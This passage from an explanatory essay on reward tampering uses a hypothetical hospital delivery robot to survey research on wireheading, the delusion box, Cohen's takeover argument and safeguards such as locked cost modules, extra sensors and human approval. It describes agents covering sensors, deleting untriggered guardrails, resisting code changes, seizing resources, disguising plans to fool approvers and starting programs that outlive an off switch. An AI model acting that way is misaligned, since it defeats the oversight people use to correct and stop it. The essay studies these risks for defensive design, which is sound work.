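None of this stops the robot from covering its scanner. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this kind of tampering using an imaginary device, the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They asked which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use it.

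The first agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of its observations. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. If its average reward without the box is $\bar r$, it will start using the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above

$$\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that earns 0.5 by doing its task honestly needs no more than 67% confidence to switch, and one that earns 0.9 needs no more than 91%. Doing the task better delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

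The second agent more closely resembles one with a hardwired cost, because its goal is a fixed function of its observations. It uses the box as soon as faking the right observations is quicker than achieving the goal. The third agent, which tries to predict its observations correctly, uses the box to make them predictable. Only the fourth, which seeks knowledge, avoids relying on the box, because it would learn nothing about the outside world from invented observations.

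An agent with a perfect fake score may still do harm. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment could change. In a simplified case, the optimal reward-seeking agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only aim was to survive, because only losing its code could lower its reward. A robot with a covered scanner might similarly have a reason to stop a nurse from uncovering it.

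### Scoring the world instead of the sensor

Bill Hibbard's remedy is to define the objective on the agent's model of the world, as in the third column of the table. The robot then predicts that covering the scanner will leave the person where they were. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he accepts that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one causes much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

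Everitt and colleagues adopt this remedy for corrupted inputs, provided the cost function can correctly interpret the agent's beliefs. Updating the world model can break this condition, as happened when retraining mixed the robot's two distances.

An agent may try to stop its world model from learning if it foresees that an update would change what its fixed cost measures. It could instead rewrite the cost to match the new model, which would mean changing the immutable module to preserve its meaning. An agent that ignores future changes to itself has neither incentive, but someone else must then keep the cost matched to the model.

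The agent's observations must also reveal the truth at least some of the time. After covering its scanner, the robot might still learn from its camera or a bump sensor that somebody was close. If it could permanently fake all its sensors, its model would no longer need to track where people were, because that information would not help predict anything the robot observed.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a second remedy for corrupted inputs, scoring the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed sequence of choices reliably completes the task, a function that rewards only that sequence will prevent tampering. But designers who knew the sequence could program it directly. A function that recognised success in many histories would be more useful, but Everitt and colleagues expect it to be harder to write.

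### Must an advanced agent pursue the signal?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a more general argument about agents that learn their goal from what they observe. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward when nurses press a button, which they do after each good delivery. The robot could conclude that good deliveries produce reward, or that button presses do. Both explanations fit everything it has seen, and no observation can show that the nurses cared about the deliveries. The robot can test the two explanations by pressing the button without making a delivery, and if the reward arrives, it has found an easier way to get it.

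In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Michael Cohen discusses the six assumptions behind this argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as people do.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal.
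4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at a game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to take over the signal. Adding the last two, Cohen concludes that people could not stop the agent, and that it would seize whatever resources helped it keep the signal secure.

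He allows for exceptions. An agent that has only seen chessboards may never consider that its reward comes from a memory cell in a computer. An agent that cares only about the next few minutes may not find the experiment worthwhile, and one that has stopped learning cannot benefit from it. These exceptions cover many useful machines, but not an agent that keeps learning about the real world and plans far ahead, which is what LeCun wants to build.

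Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes that trained agents aim at reward. Reward during training strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and the resulting agent may care about something else. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran to the end of the level even when that earned it nothing. Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward deliberately. An agent that gets 50 attempts at each of many unfamiliar video games has to work out what raises the score and then do it. One answer is that a player can use the score to learn a game without wanting a score obtained by cheating.

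The answer probably depends on the training method. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target?* notes that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimise reward. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes argues that a planning agent is generally trying to do something other than maximise its reward signal.

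Part of Cohen's argument doesn't apply to LeCun's planner, because the planner has the cost function and doesn't need to infer it from a signal. Turner's claim is less reassuring for this planner, because it calculates the cost of every imagined state and searches for a low total. If the cost depends on sensor readings, the robot can have a reason to fake them even if it never learned to pursue a signal.

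Cohen makes much the same distinction in his criticism of Everitt and colleagues. He considers changes to a known reward function a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a model, but thinks such agents would still corrupt the function's inputs. He also rejects their remedy for input corruption, which he says would require people to write a perfect model of the world by hand. This objection seems too strong for a proximity term, which needs only a reliable estimate of distance. It is more convincing for a term meant to protect a patient's welfare, because the designers would have to know which part of a learned model represented welfare.

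The critic could still learn to favour tampering. Suppose a sheet falls over the scanner, and the robot records no proximity costs for an hour in a crowded ward. If the intrinsic cost uses the scanner's reading, the critic may learn that a covered scanner predicts a low cost. The planner would then assign some value to covering it again, even if nobody trained the robot to do so.

### A guardrail that has never been triggered

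Byrnes raises a different worry, that an agent that understood its own design might delete a cost term before it was needed. The critic learns from past costs, so a term that has never been above zero has not influenced what the agent currently tries to do.

Suppose the robot has a guardrail that adds a cost of 1,000 each time it traps someone in lift doors, and it has never trapped anyone. Checking the doors adds 0.1 to its delay cost on each ride. Without the guardrail, it would skip the check and trap someone about once in 5,000 rides. Over the next 1,000 rides, deleting the guardrail would reduce its delay cost by 100 but cause 0.2 accidents on average, with an expected cost of 200 under the present cost function.

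A planner that simulated all 1,000 rides and applied the intrinsic cost directly would keep the guardrail. Even though the cost term has never been triggered in reality, the planner can trigger it in simulation. But if the planner simulates only the next minute and relies on the critic for the rest, it calculates a saving of 100 and no loss, because the critic has learned the cost of delay from thousands of rides but has no data on accidents.

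Direct evaluation therefore addresses Byrnes's worry only for accidents that fall within the planner's horizon and that the world model can predict. Designers can improve on this without waiting for a real accident, by applying the fixed cost to thousands of simulated accidents and training the critic on the results. Byrnes's worry would remain for accidents that nobody thought to simulate.

### Evidence from current models

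Experiments on language models have found some tampering, though the models were not planners with an intrinsic cost. In *Does self-evaluation enable wireheading in language models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) found that models inflated their own grades more when the grades determined their reward than when the grades did not count, so control over the reward was at least part of the reason.

Changing the reward function itself seems to be rarer. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on progressively more serious ways of gaming its instructions, then gave it a chance to alter its own reward function. The model altered it in well under 1% of roughly 33,000 trials. Turner thinks this supports his view. It might also mean the model was not yet very good at tampering. A rate below 1% would still matter for an agent with thousands of opportunities a day.

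Good behaviour in ordinary tests reveals little about which goal an agent has. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model pursuing the grader's approval acts like one pursuing the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Likewise, a robot that keeps away from people and a robot that keeps its scanner readings high behave identically until something makes the readings wrong.

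### Locks, second sensors and human checks

Designers could put the intrinsic cost on a separate chip that the rest of the robot can read but not change. This would be cheap and would also keep out hackers and owners who find the guardrails inconvenient. It would not stop the robot from changing the input to the intrinsic cost, for example by putting a towel over the scanner.

Designers also need to protect the sensor. Many industrial safety scanners already stop a machine when something blocks their window. If the robot's scanner did this, and a technician took long enough restarting the robot to add 100 to the delay cost, covering the scanner would be far worse than waiting. A ceiling camera, out of reach of the robot's arm, could provide a second measurement.

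Giving a guardrail its own scanner prevents the configurator from directing the guardrail's attention elsewhere, but it also lets the robot cover that scanner and still see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has less reason to corrupt observations that it also needs for its own decisions. If the robot steers with the same scanner, covering it means driving blind. If this adds 8 to the expected cost of the plan, the total in the middle column rises from 5 to 13, and the robot waits.

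Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely as agents become more capable, and prefer to remove the reason for tampering. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, doubts that this is enough. He concludes that the problem remains unsolved for very capable self-improving machines, though many people expect such machines to choose to leave their objectives alone. Isolation and encryption may be enough for a delivery robot with a simple arm and no permission to change its own software, but an agent whose job is to write and install software is much harder to keep from tampering.

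People could also approve each action before the agent takes it. A nurse would object to a robot that reached for a towel and then its scanner. Cohen argues that this adds almost no safety against a very advanced agent, because any plan to gain control would already have to look innocent. That is persuasive for an agent that can plan a long deception, but human checks could still catch many clumsier attempts and show the designers what to fix. The approvals should not feed into the cost, or the agent would have a reason to manipulate the people who give them.

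An off switch is useful only while stopping the agent also stops its plan. Cohen describes an agent that, before anyone notices a problem, starts a second program to protect its reward. Switching off the agent would leave that program running.
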